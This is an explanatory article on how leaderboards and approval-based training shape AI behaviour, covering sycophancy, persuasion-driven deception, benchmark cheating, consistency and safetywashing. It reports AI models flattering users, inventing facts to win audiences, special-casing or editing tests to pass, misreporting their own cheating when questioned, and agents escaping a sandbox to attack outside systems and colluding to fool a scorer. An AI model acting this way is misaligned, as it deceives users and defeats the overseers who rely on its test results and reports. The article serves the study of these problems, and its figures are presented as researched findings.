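In July 2026 Arena published a study comparing users' votes with the factual accuracy of the answers. Software divided each answer into claims and left out opinions and anything else it couldn't check on the web. AI agents then searched for evidence and estimated the probability that each claim was true. The answer with the higher average probability won the factual comparison, regardless of the user's vote. The study covered more than 2 million claims from about 130,000 text battles and 40,000 battles between models with web search.

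About 87% of the claims in the text battles were true. Answers contained five claims on average, so there were roughly two false claims for every three answers. Models' ratings for preference and factuality had a weak positive correlation. Arena describes the two as "largely orthogonal", meaning that one is a poor predictor of the other. Most of the top models lost points as Arena gave factuality more weight. Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level, while GPT and Grok models rose or stayed level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 fell sharply.

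The changes over time are more relevant to the effect of competition. Preference ratings rose at nearly every company, but factuality followed several different paths:

- OpenAI was the only company whose models became steadily more factual.
- Anthropic's and Google's models stayed at about the same level over the past year, and the older Gemini 2.5 models remained Google's most factual.
- Grok 4.1 was much less factual than Grok 4, but later versions improved.
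- Muse Spark 1.1 was much more factual than Meta's previous model, although it still trailed the leaders.

Factuality therefore drifted while popularity rose. OpenAI's record suggests that companies can win votes without sacrificing accuracy. Still, the data don't rule out that some companies would have made more factual models if they had cared less about votes.

The factuality score also has a weakness, because it averages the truth of an answer's claims regardless of how many are false. An answer with 18 true claims out of 20 scores higher than one with 4 out of 5, despite having twice as many errors. The score's treatment of abstention is more sensible, since an answer with no checkable claims scores the same as a truthful one and higher than a false one.

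Arena offers a ranking that combines votes with factuality, giving factuality a weight of 25%. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that users have to switch it on under the site's filters. In the default ranking, a false claim lowers a model's score only if it changes someone's vote.

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* also scored the accuracy of Arena answers, using a single AI model as the judge. More capable models were more accurate on average, but most of the variation in accuracy was between answers from the same model. A high-ranking model may therefore be a reasonable choice overall and still be wrong on a particular question. Both studies relied on AI to decide what was true, so their figures include the judges' mistakes.

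There is much less evidence on sycophancy. Voters' preference for a positive tone suggests they may also favor agreement, but a cheerful answer can still correct a user's mistake. The best-known case of flattery, OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025, came to light through ordinary use of ChatGPT, not through Arena votes. A direct test would show voters two answers of similar length and tone, one that endorses a user's false belief and one that corrects it. To find out whether any preference for agreement also changes the models that companies release, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with and without rewards based on votes, then measure how often each one agrees with a mistaken user.

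## Training for approval: the GPT-4o update and a simulated market

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, because it flattered users and endorsed their bad ideas. Later that year two Stanford researchers trained small models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and most of the models became somewhat more deceptive. Both cases involved training for approval, and published accounts describe what the training rewarded and how the models' behaviour changed.

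### How the flattering update passed its tests

OpenAI shapes ChatGPT's behaviour partly by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the reward for each answer combines signals for whether it is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules for its models, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations.

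OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Suppose, for example, that the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If users' ratings make up 20% of the total, the frank answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

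Before the release, the update generally did well in the standard tests of mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and in A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o and had rules discouraging it, but none of the launch tests measured it. The company released the update because the trial users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

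The A/B tests measured usage, side-by-side preferences, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training had just rewarded the model for those same ratings, so the tests were not an independent check, and the model would probably have done well whether or not its answers were better. Willison thinks OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the testers' impressions. This is easier to see in hindsight, because OpenAI had no measure of sycophancy to weigh against the good results.

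The update reached users on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had noticed a problem, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a case reported by Bloomberg in which ChatGPT gave slogans celebrating hunger to a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for encouragement.

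### Whether users' ratings were the cause

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published just after the withdrawal, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer, more cautious account on 2 May said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that users' ratings had probably amplified it. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

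OpenAI has not published an experiment in which it retrained the model without the new signal. Its account is good evidence about the sequence of events, but it shows only that users' ratings likely contributed.

Research on users supports this explanation. Jason Lee's *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (2026), an article on the Korean site Prism Agenda, describes a study by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. In experiments with 2,405 people, those who talked to a sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise. They also trusted that model more and were more eager to use it again. A company that rewards a model for satisfying users in the short term will therefore tend to reward flattery, unless another signal counteracts it.

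Sycophancy extended beyond the faulty GPT-4o update. The same study tested 11 models on about 2,000 stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Most commenters had blamed the writer in each of these stories, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of them.

A company may lose some goodwill by making its model less sycophantic. Surge AI recounts that when GPT-5 replaced the older models in ChatGPT in August 2025, some users complained that it was stiff, robotic and less personable than GPT-4o. But a model can be warm without being sycophantic, and users may also have resented losing their usual model without warning.

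### Later sycophancy scores

After the incident, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B tests looked good. Other changes included an early trial for volunteers, more weight on hands-on testing and public notice of even small updates.

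Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported results on messages that resembled real conversations and could elicit sycophancy. Lower scores are better.

| Model | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (latest version) | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 |

In early trials with real users, the fast version of GPT-5 gave sycophantic answers less often than the latest version of GPT-4o, by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Because that was not the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had withdrawn, the improvement went beyond undoing the April mistake.

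OpenAI had reduced sycophancy by scoring answers for it during training and using the scores as a reward. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the system card, welcomes the reduction but warns that training against a fault may teach a model to hide it better. The fall in sycophancy in real conversations is some evidence against this, because those conversations were not a fixed test. But the graders, human or automated, could still have missed subtle flattery.

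OpenAI has also begun to test for related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025) introduced a test for this. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a harder version, in which simulated users hold long conversations with the model, and reports that Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

Anthropic measures sycophancy on a different scale, from 1 to 10, on which lower is better. The score counts unprompted and excessive praise, agreement or apology. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) cites averages of 1.60 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 1.77 for Opus 5, from about 4,000 automated investigations of each model. These scores cannot be compared with OpenAI's to determine which company's models flatter users less.

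Outside research is less favourable. Губайловский's *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* reports on a Stanford study that followed known weaknesses of language models over time. Nearly half of them disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, and the newest models hardly ever invented references. But three weaknesses grew, including agreeing with the user. The companies' results show that sycophancy can fall when a developer trains against it, but not that it has fallen across the industry.

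The GPT-4o incident did not involve a public ranking. The closest parallel is a developer that trains on Arena votes, which also reward answers that please users immediately. However, Arena voters see two answers side by side, so a frank answer may make flattery in the other easier to notice, while ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up have usually seen only one answer.

### Simulated customers, voters and readers

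In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for an audience and compared them with the same models before training. Each model wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of candidates for the US Congress, and social media posts from news articles. El and Zou instructed the models to be persuasive but to stay faithful to the source. Each of the three tasks used 1,024 sources for training and another 1,024 for testing.

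OpenAI's GPT-4o mini played the audience of 20 characters. They included Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and a bitter actor from the film *Galaxy Quest*. Each character read two messages about the same source, wrote down its thoughts and chose one of the messages.

El and Zou trained two small models with downloadable weights, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model writes two messages, the audience votes, and training teaches the model to imitate the winner. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is:

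loss = −log P(winning message | source)

The second method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict what each member of the audience thought:

loss = −log P(winning message | source) − Σᵢ log P(thoughts of member i | source, both messages)

Neither formula contains a term for truth. If a pitch with an invented detail wins, the model learns to imitate it, invention included.

El and Zou had GPT-4o check for harmful content by answering fixed questions about the messages. A message counted as disinformation if it introduced a number that was not in the source, and as populism if it used charged phrases such as "take back". Two other questions covered unfair or deceptive sales practices and encouragement of dangerous or illegal acts. In one example, the untrained model's message did not mention what a watch case was made of, while the message from the model trained with text feedback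 described it as silicone, a detail that was not in the product description. In another, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model's post put the number at 80.

### The gains beside the harms

El and Zou (ICML 2026) report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in votes came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. A 7.5% gain in social media engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

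The gains and harms are measured differently, so their percentages are not comparable. Gains are percentage points above a 50% win rate. A 6.3% gain means the trained model won 56.3% of its contests with the untrained one. Harms are relative increases, often from a very low starting point. The table gives the actual share of messages that GPT-4o flagged. Where two gains appear, the first is for rejection fine-tuning and the second for text feedback.

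| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Harm | Before training | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.1, 0.5 | Deceptive marketing | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 6.3, 5.9 | Deceptive marketing | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 2.4, 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| | | Populism | 26.7% | 30.0% | 29.9% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.2, 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
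| | | Populism | 23.0% | 24.5% | 25.0% |
| Social media, Qwen | 5.4, 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| | | Harmful encouragement | 1.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.8, 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |
| | | Harmful encouragement | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.4% |

The abstract also combines results from different trained models. Both sales figures come from Llama, but the gain is from the version trained with rejection fine-tuning and the harm is from the version trained with text feedback. In the election figures, the gain comes from Llama and the harms from Qwen. Only the social media figures describe the same trained model.

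The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is very weak evidence, because it amounts to about three more flagged pitches out of 1,024. GPT-4o judged the pitches three times. In two of those runs it flagged the same share, 2.54%, before and after training, so the whole difference comes from the other run.

The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much more convincing. The number of flagged posts rose from about 17 to 49 out of 1,024, and all three judging runs gave similar results. Llama also became more popular after training on the same task, but it wrote less disinformation.

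The harmful messages can't account for most of the gains in sales and on social media. With text feedback, Llama's win rate in sales rose by 5.9 points, while the share of pitches flagged rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional flagged pitch turned a certain loss into a win, deception would account for at most 0.3 points of the gain. By the same reasoning, disinformation could account for at most 3.1 points of Qwen's 7.5-point gain on social media. Unless GPT-4o missed a great deal of deception, the models mostly won by other means, and the deception was largely a side effect.

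### When the audience changed

El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income, and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. Every trained model again beat its untrained version, often by more than before. But harm rose in only 13 of the 20 combinations of model, training method and type of harm, and fell in the other seven. With the first audience, it had risen in 18.

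Populism and deceptive marketing increased in every combination with both audiences. With the second audience, election disinformation did not change on average, and harmful encouragement fell by 5.7%. El and Zou suggest that populist and exaggerated language appeals to almost everyone, while other tactics depend on a reader's beliefs and experience, but they did not test this. The results show that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more deceptive, at least by these measures.

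### Doubts about the measurements

People who labelled 100 messages agreed with GPT-4o on 88 of them. This is reassuring about clear cases, but half of the sample were positive examples, whereas GPT-4o flagged only about 1% to 3% of the sales pitches in the experiment, so even a small rate of false alarms would matter. The questions are also imperfect. The one about disinformation misses any lie that doesn't involve a number, and a candidate who promises to "fight for the people" is not necessarily deceiving anyone.

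A larger gap is that the experiment had no control group trained on randomly chosen messages instead of winning ones, so some of the harm could have come from additional training of any kind. Qwen's sales results give some reason to suspect this, since its flagged pitches rose by more than half under rejection fine-tuning while its win rate hardly changed.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) shows why such a comparison matters. Its researchers trained agents on dialogues graded for deception, rewarding business success in one version and honesty in the other. The agents' lies succeeded 41% of the time before training, 77% after training for business success and 76% after training for honesty. The training dialogues therefore mattered more than which goal was rewarded.

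That paper also offers a partial counterexample to *Moloch's Bargain*. Rewarding business outcomes did not clearly raise the rate of deception above its initial 51%, although some estimates were up to 8 points higher. Combining honesty training with a reward for outcomes reduced the rate to 40%. The agents and tasks differed from those in El and Zou's experiment, which no one seems to have directly replicated.

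### From a simulated audience to a leaderboard

El and Zou showed pairs of sales pitches to real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), almost the same as its win rate with the simulated customers. El and Zou treated these choices as 925 independent observations, which overstates the certainty because they came from only 38 people and 49 products. They also did not test whether training on real people's choices would make a model more deceptive. They note that real users may know enough to penalise invented facts.

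Researchers disagree about how far simulated participants can stand in for real ones. *Position* (2025) argues that such simulations are promising but lists sycophancy and bias among the problems to solve. Hullman and Broska (2026) find little consensus on how to show that simulations are valid for studying human behaviour. In El and Zou's simulated market, one model played the whole audience, and they acknowledge that it may have favoured texts that resembled its own style.

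Competition also doesn't always reward more lying. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), AI agents competed to win bids, and most deceived even when nobody had mentioned deception. Giving them explicit permission to deceive increased the density of their lies but did not help them win more often. The paper still concludes, in its subtitle, that deception wins when agents evolve.

Arena is the public leaderboard most like the simulated market, because its users also choose between two texts and may not check the facts. But sales pitches and campaign statements are meant to persuade, whereas many Arena users want an explanation or working code. The experiment is less relevant to tests with an answer key, where persuasive wording doesn't raise the score of a false answer and an invented detail helps only if it happens to match the key.

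## Coding and agent tests: pass rates, cheating and consistency

On most coding and agent leaderboards, a program grades the work, so a friendly tone doesn't raise the score. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands and editing files. Its headline score is usually a pass rate, the share of tasks on which the grader accepts its work. A pass rate doesn't show whether the agent did the work as intended or would succeed if it tried again.

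### What a pass records

Each task in SWE-bench, one of the most widely advertised coding benchmarks, gives the agent a copy of a real software project and a description of a problem to fix. After the agent changes the code, the grader runs a set of tests, each of which calls part of the program and compares the result with an expected one. The agent passes if all the tests succeed. Many cybersecurity benchmarks use a simpler rule. The testers hide a "flag", a sequence of letters and numbers, in a simulated computer system, and the agent passes if it submits the flag.

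Neither kind of grader checks how the agent got its result. Suppose a shop needs a function that adds 20% tax to a price, and the tests use prices of 10, 50 and 200. A correct program multiplies the price by 1.2. A special-cased program lists the three tested prices with their answers and returns 0 for any other price.

| Price | In the tests? | Correct total | Honest program | Special-cased program |
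|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 50 | Yes | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 200 | Yes | 240 | 240 | 240 |
| 35 | No | 42 | 42 | 0 |

Both programs pass every test, so they add the same amount to the pass rate, but the special-cased one would charge nothing for any item priced at 35. A tester who kept some prices secret would catch it. Secret tests don't catch every kind of reward hacking, though, because an agent that copies a published solution from the web will pass those too.

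Undetected cheating raises an agent's pass rate, unlike overconfidence, which left an image classifier's accuracy score unchanged. The security company Dreadnode ran 22 models on 23 hacking exercises (Kouremetis, 2026, *Every Model Cheats*). The average pass rate was 41.5%, but 26.1% without the passes that involved cheating.

Part of that gap depends on what counts as cheating. Dreadnode counted looking up published solutions as cheating, although the instructions in those runs had not forbidden it. When Dreadnode prohibited this and threatened automatic failure, the share of runs with attempted cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still got some of their passes by cheating.

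### Tests that an honest agent must fail

Researchers usually detect cheating by having people or other language models read the records of an agent's work. Efroni (2026) notes in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that both can be unreliable, and instead plants shortcuts whose use software can detect. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) also avoid relying on such reviewers, by changing the tests for tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench to contradict the written instructions. In one case, the correct result under the instructions was 2, but the altered test expected 3.

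The researchers told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a flawed one. An agent that followed these instructions would pass none of the tasks, so an agent's pass rate is its cheating rate.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected answer had changed and 54% of those in which a new test contradicted an existing one. On LiveCodeBench, whose tasks are smaller, it passed only 2.9% of those with one changed answer. More capable models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, but Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

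On the contradictory LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under looser instructions and 1% of the time under the strictest. The wording of the instructions had no significant effect on scores on the original benchmark. A developer could therefore have prevented most of this cheating without losing points, but would have had no reason to try if they looked only at the score.

When agents could resubmit their work after seeing which tests had failed, the average pass rate on ordinary SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and cheating on the contradictory tasks rose from 33% to 38%. Someone who tuned the set-up for the pass rate alone would therefore choose the version with more cheating. Giving agents the option to hand the task to a human cut GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, with a fairly small drop in ordinary performance. It reduced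 Claude Opus 4.1's cheating much less.

These rates describe an extreme situation, because no honest solution would pass and the agents could read and edit the tests. They don't show how many passes on the ordinary benchmarks come from cheating.

### Cheating when an honest solution exists

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) gave 13 models tasks, such as processing data or searching computer logs, that they could solve either honestly or by taking shortcuts. The benchmark scores correctness and cheating separately, so a run can be both correct and dishonest. Cheating rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

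The most informative comparison is between R1-Zero and DeepSeek-V3, which cheated at a rate of only 0.6%. The two models share an architecture and pretraining, but V3's post-training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero's consisted of reinforcement learning. This is good evidence that post-training caused the difference in cheating, but the two procedures differed in more than the use of rewards. The samples were also small, with 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks for each model.

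Closing the shortcuts reduced cheating by 88% without lowering the success rate, so the agents had mostly not needed them. But on harder versions of the tasks, models that had rarely cheated did so more often.

*Countdown-Code* (2026) followed small models during training on a reward that they could also earn by cheating. Some learned to cheat, and they began when their true reward, which counted only real solutions, had stopped rising or started to fall. The cheating then carried over to other programming tests. This is more direct evidence that training towards a score can produce cheating, although the researchers had deliberately made the reward easy to exploit.

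Difficulty also matters for the leading models. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) selected hard programming tasks by running agents on each candidate task several times and measuring how much the results varied. Nearly every model tried to obtain answers instead of working them out, even though the researchers had secured the test environment against this. These tasks are harder than most everyday programming, but leaderboards also tend to get harder, because developers replace a benchmark when the best models have nearly solved it and it no longer separates them. Competition may therefore shift towards the tasks on which agents cheat most.

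### The UK institute's test of five models

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of its own hacking tests. It defined cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut outside the scope of the task or against its rules. A language model read the full record of each run and flagged attempts to cheat. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates for 475 runs of each model.

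| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

With 475 runs each, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. The true rates may be higher because the monitor could have missed cases. The figures count attempts, whether or not they worked. AISI also reviews runs by hand before it publishes capability results, so that cheating doesn't inflate them.

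AISI found no correlation between a model's capability and its cheating rate, and inferred that the details of training matter a great deal. The inference is plausible, but five models from two companies are too few to rule out that capability and cheating are related.

The institute also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. They did not reliably report their attempts, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Constantin's article presents this as a refusal to admit wrongdoing, but AISI points out that a model that called its action acceptable may have misunderstood the rules. Either way, testers can't rely on asking a model whether it did something prohibited.

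Reading the model's written reasoning didn't reliably reveal the cheating either, because the reasoning often didn't mention it. In some cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway. In Thaman's benchmark, by contrast, 72% of the cheating episodes included an explicit justification. The models and tasks were different, so reasoning may be a useful clue only in some settings.

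Some attempts reached beyond the test. AISI had set up one task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems, and set off a security alert but did no damage. In a more serious case that month, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer.

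### From 0.8% to 62.8%

The widest published comparison of current models comes from the AI security company Gray Swan. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched on 1 December 2026, covers 17 benchmarks, including tests of resistance to misuse. The tracker's reward hacking benchmark tests agents in 25 scenarios across 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to Faisal. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so developers can't train on them.

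| Model | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Gray Swan tested 20 models in all. The four with downloadable weights had rates from 16.6% to 44.1%.

Small differences in the table mean little. The confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and a model that cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario, and never in the other 24 scenarios, would score 0.8%. But chance can't explain the difference between about 1% and more than 50%.

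The benchmark's definition of cheating is broad, covering both tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up space in storage shared by several teams, deleted a large file that another team was still using. Many people would call that carelessness, but it also satisfies a simple check for free space, which doesn't measure the harm to the other team. The company pays for its public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

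GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the strongest models available, so a developer can reach a high pass rate without a model that cheats often. Cheating may still help a weaker model climb the rankings on a badly protected benchmark, and the tracker can't show what Astra would have scored elsewhere had OpenAI trained it differently. The pattern also differs from the one in ImpossibleBench a year earlier, when more capable models tended to cheat more, so capability alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model cheats more or less.

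### Whether measuring cheating reduced it

Cheating rates have fallen between some generations of models. On Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than a third as often as Claude Opus 5. Google's Gemini 4 models had rates between 8.0% and 19.5%, far below Gemini 3.8 Flash. That comparison is less clear, because Flash is Google's name for its faster, cheaper models, and a larger model from the same generation might have cheated less.

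These releases came after researchers had begun to publish cheating rates, but the timing is weak evidence that publication caused the improvement. Gray Swan's tracker can't have caused it, because the tracker appeared after the models. AISI's figures show no clear decline from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. The GPT-6.2 models have much lower rates, but on a different test, so the results can't be combined into a single trend.

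The tracker measures behaviour but can't show which training changes produced it. Developers also examine the problem, as Anthropic does in its system card for Fable 5.2. Thaman also cites earlier work in which Anthropic found that learning to cheat on coding tasks could lead to deception and sabotage in other settings, and that some countermeasures reduced these effects.

That finding gives developers a reason to discourage cheating even when it would raise a benchmark score. Companies that buy coding agents also want software that works, which gives developers a second reason. Both reasons may have contributed to the lower rates, and so may better-secured training tasks, which leave fewer shortcuts to reward. The published rates don't show which of these factors mattered.

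### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An average pass rate also hides how consistently an agent succeeds. Suppose two agents attempt the same 100 tasks. The steady agent always solves 75 of them and never solves the other 25. The erratic agent has a 75% chance of solving each task on each attempt. If p is the chance of success on one attempt and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of succeeding in all k attempts = pᵏ

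chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With four attempts at each task, the expected results are:

| Agent | Average pass rate | Solved at least once | Solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Erratic | 75% | 99.6% | 31.6% |

A leaderboard based on average pass rate would show a tie between an erratic agent and a steady one with the same average. The erratic agent is more useful to a programmer who can check each result and try again. The steady agent is safer for unattended work, provided someone knows which tasks it can do. Variation between attempts also adds noise to rankings on tests such as SWE-bench.

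*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Google DeepMind built to measure consistency. The benchmark contains 544 easy prompts in families of four closely related ones. One prompt asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A model gets full credit for a family only if it succeeds consistently across the related prompts and across repeated attempts.

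The top five of the 18 models in the study answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. All five solved every family when one success in four attempts was enough. When they had to be right every time, their scores fell to between 80.5% and 92.4%, with an average of 85.8%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, identifies the leader as GPT-6.2 Astra, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Google's own Gemini 4 Neon.

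The differences among weaker models were much larger. Twelve models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each solved between 98.5% and 100% of the families at least once, but the share they solved every time ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. A leaderboard that allowed four tries would have made a very unreliable model look almost as good as the best one. The models with the highest single-attempt scores were also fairly consistent, so there is no sign here that developers had to give up consistency to get accuracy.

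The exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an initial prompt only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong in four attempts. Two of those models were from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, so the prompts could be slightly harder for later Google and Anthropic models. Most of the wrong answers (73%) involved interpreting images, where giving the models more time to reason helped much less than it did on text.

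Kelly and colleagues limited the exam to single replies so that the results would depend on the model and not on the tools around it. The exam therefore doesn't measure how consistently an agent can finish a long programming task. A consistency score also can't replace a check for cheating, because the special-cased tax program passes its three tests every time.

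## Whether safety and honesty rise with capability across models

Some of the strongest models of late 2026 also have the lowest cheating rates on Gray Swan's test. If good properties generally improve with capability, developers who compete only on capability will improve them anyway, and it matters less that leaderboards leave them out.

There are plausible reasons to expect safety and honesty to rise with capability. A model that knows more has fewer gaps to fill with invented facts. A model that understands instructions better can follow an instruction not to discriminate, and misspelled or reworded questions should confuse it less. But greater ability could also make a model more useful to criminals, or better at working out what a user wants to hear. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) considered such arguments a poor guide and measured the relationship instead.

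### A single capability score

The researchers tested 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They rescaled the results so that every benchmark had the same average and spread, then applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most:

capability score = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Each z is a model's rescaled result on one benchmark, and each w is that benchmark's weight. This single score captured 71% of the variation in the results, because models that do well on one of these benchmarks usually do well on the others.

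They then compared the models' order on capability with their order on each safety test, using Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated. For example, if five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety, Σd² is 4 and ρ is 0.8. Pairs of ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68.

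The table gives some of the results. A positive number means that more capable models did better on the safety test.

| Test | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people tend to prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
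| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests despite attempts to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacking knowledge relevant to biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A company could improve its results on them by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the link to capability depended on the type of question. More capable models did better when the text contained the answer (a correlation of 0.77) but slightly worse when the text was ambiguous and the model should not have picked anyone (−0.37). The researchers criticise Google DeepMind for citing the first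 type of question as a safety measure.

The negative results need different interpretations. The WMDP result is almost automatic, because the test consists of questions about dangerous science and counts correct answers against the model. It indicates that a more capable model could do more damage if its safeguards failed, but not how easily they fail. Sycophancy is a behavioural tendency, so its correlation with capability is better evidence that a good property was getting worse.

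The weaker correlations may be due to chance. With 26 independent models, chance alone would produce a correlation beyond ±0.39 about one time in 20, and models from the same company are not independent. The sample is also old. Its most capable models included Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x22B, which are far weaker than today's leading models. OpenAI has since reduced sycophancy by training against it.

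The correlation between capability and a property such as truthfulness can even reverse between generations of models. On TruthfulQA, larger models at first did worse because they had learned more of the misconceptions in their training text, but later, still larger models did better.

### Calibration by two measures

Whether calibration improved with capability depended on how the researchers measured it. One measure was the Brier score, the squared-error penalty that Damani and colleagues built into their training reward. For a model's confidence in its chosen answer, its average has two parts:

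Brier score = average of (a − c)² + average of a(1 − a)

Here c is the stated confidence and a is the share of answers given at that confidence that are right. The first part measures calibration. Its square root is the root mean square (RMS) calibration error, a close relative of the expected calibration error used for image classifiers. The second part does not depend on whether the stated confidence is correct, and it is small when a model is highly accurate. Lower is better on both measures, but they can rank two models in opposite orders:

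| Model | Confidence | Accuracy | First part | Second part | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
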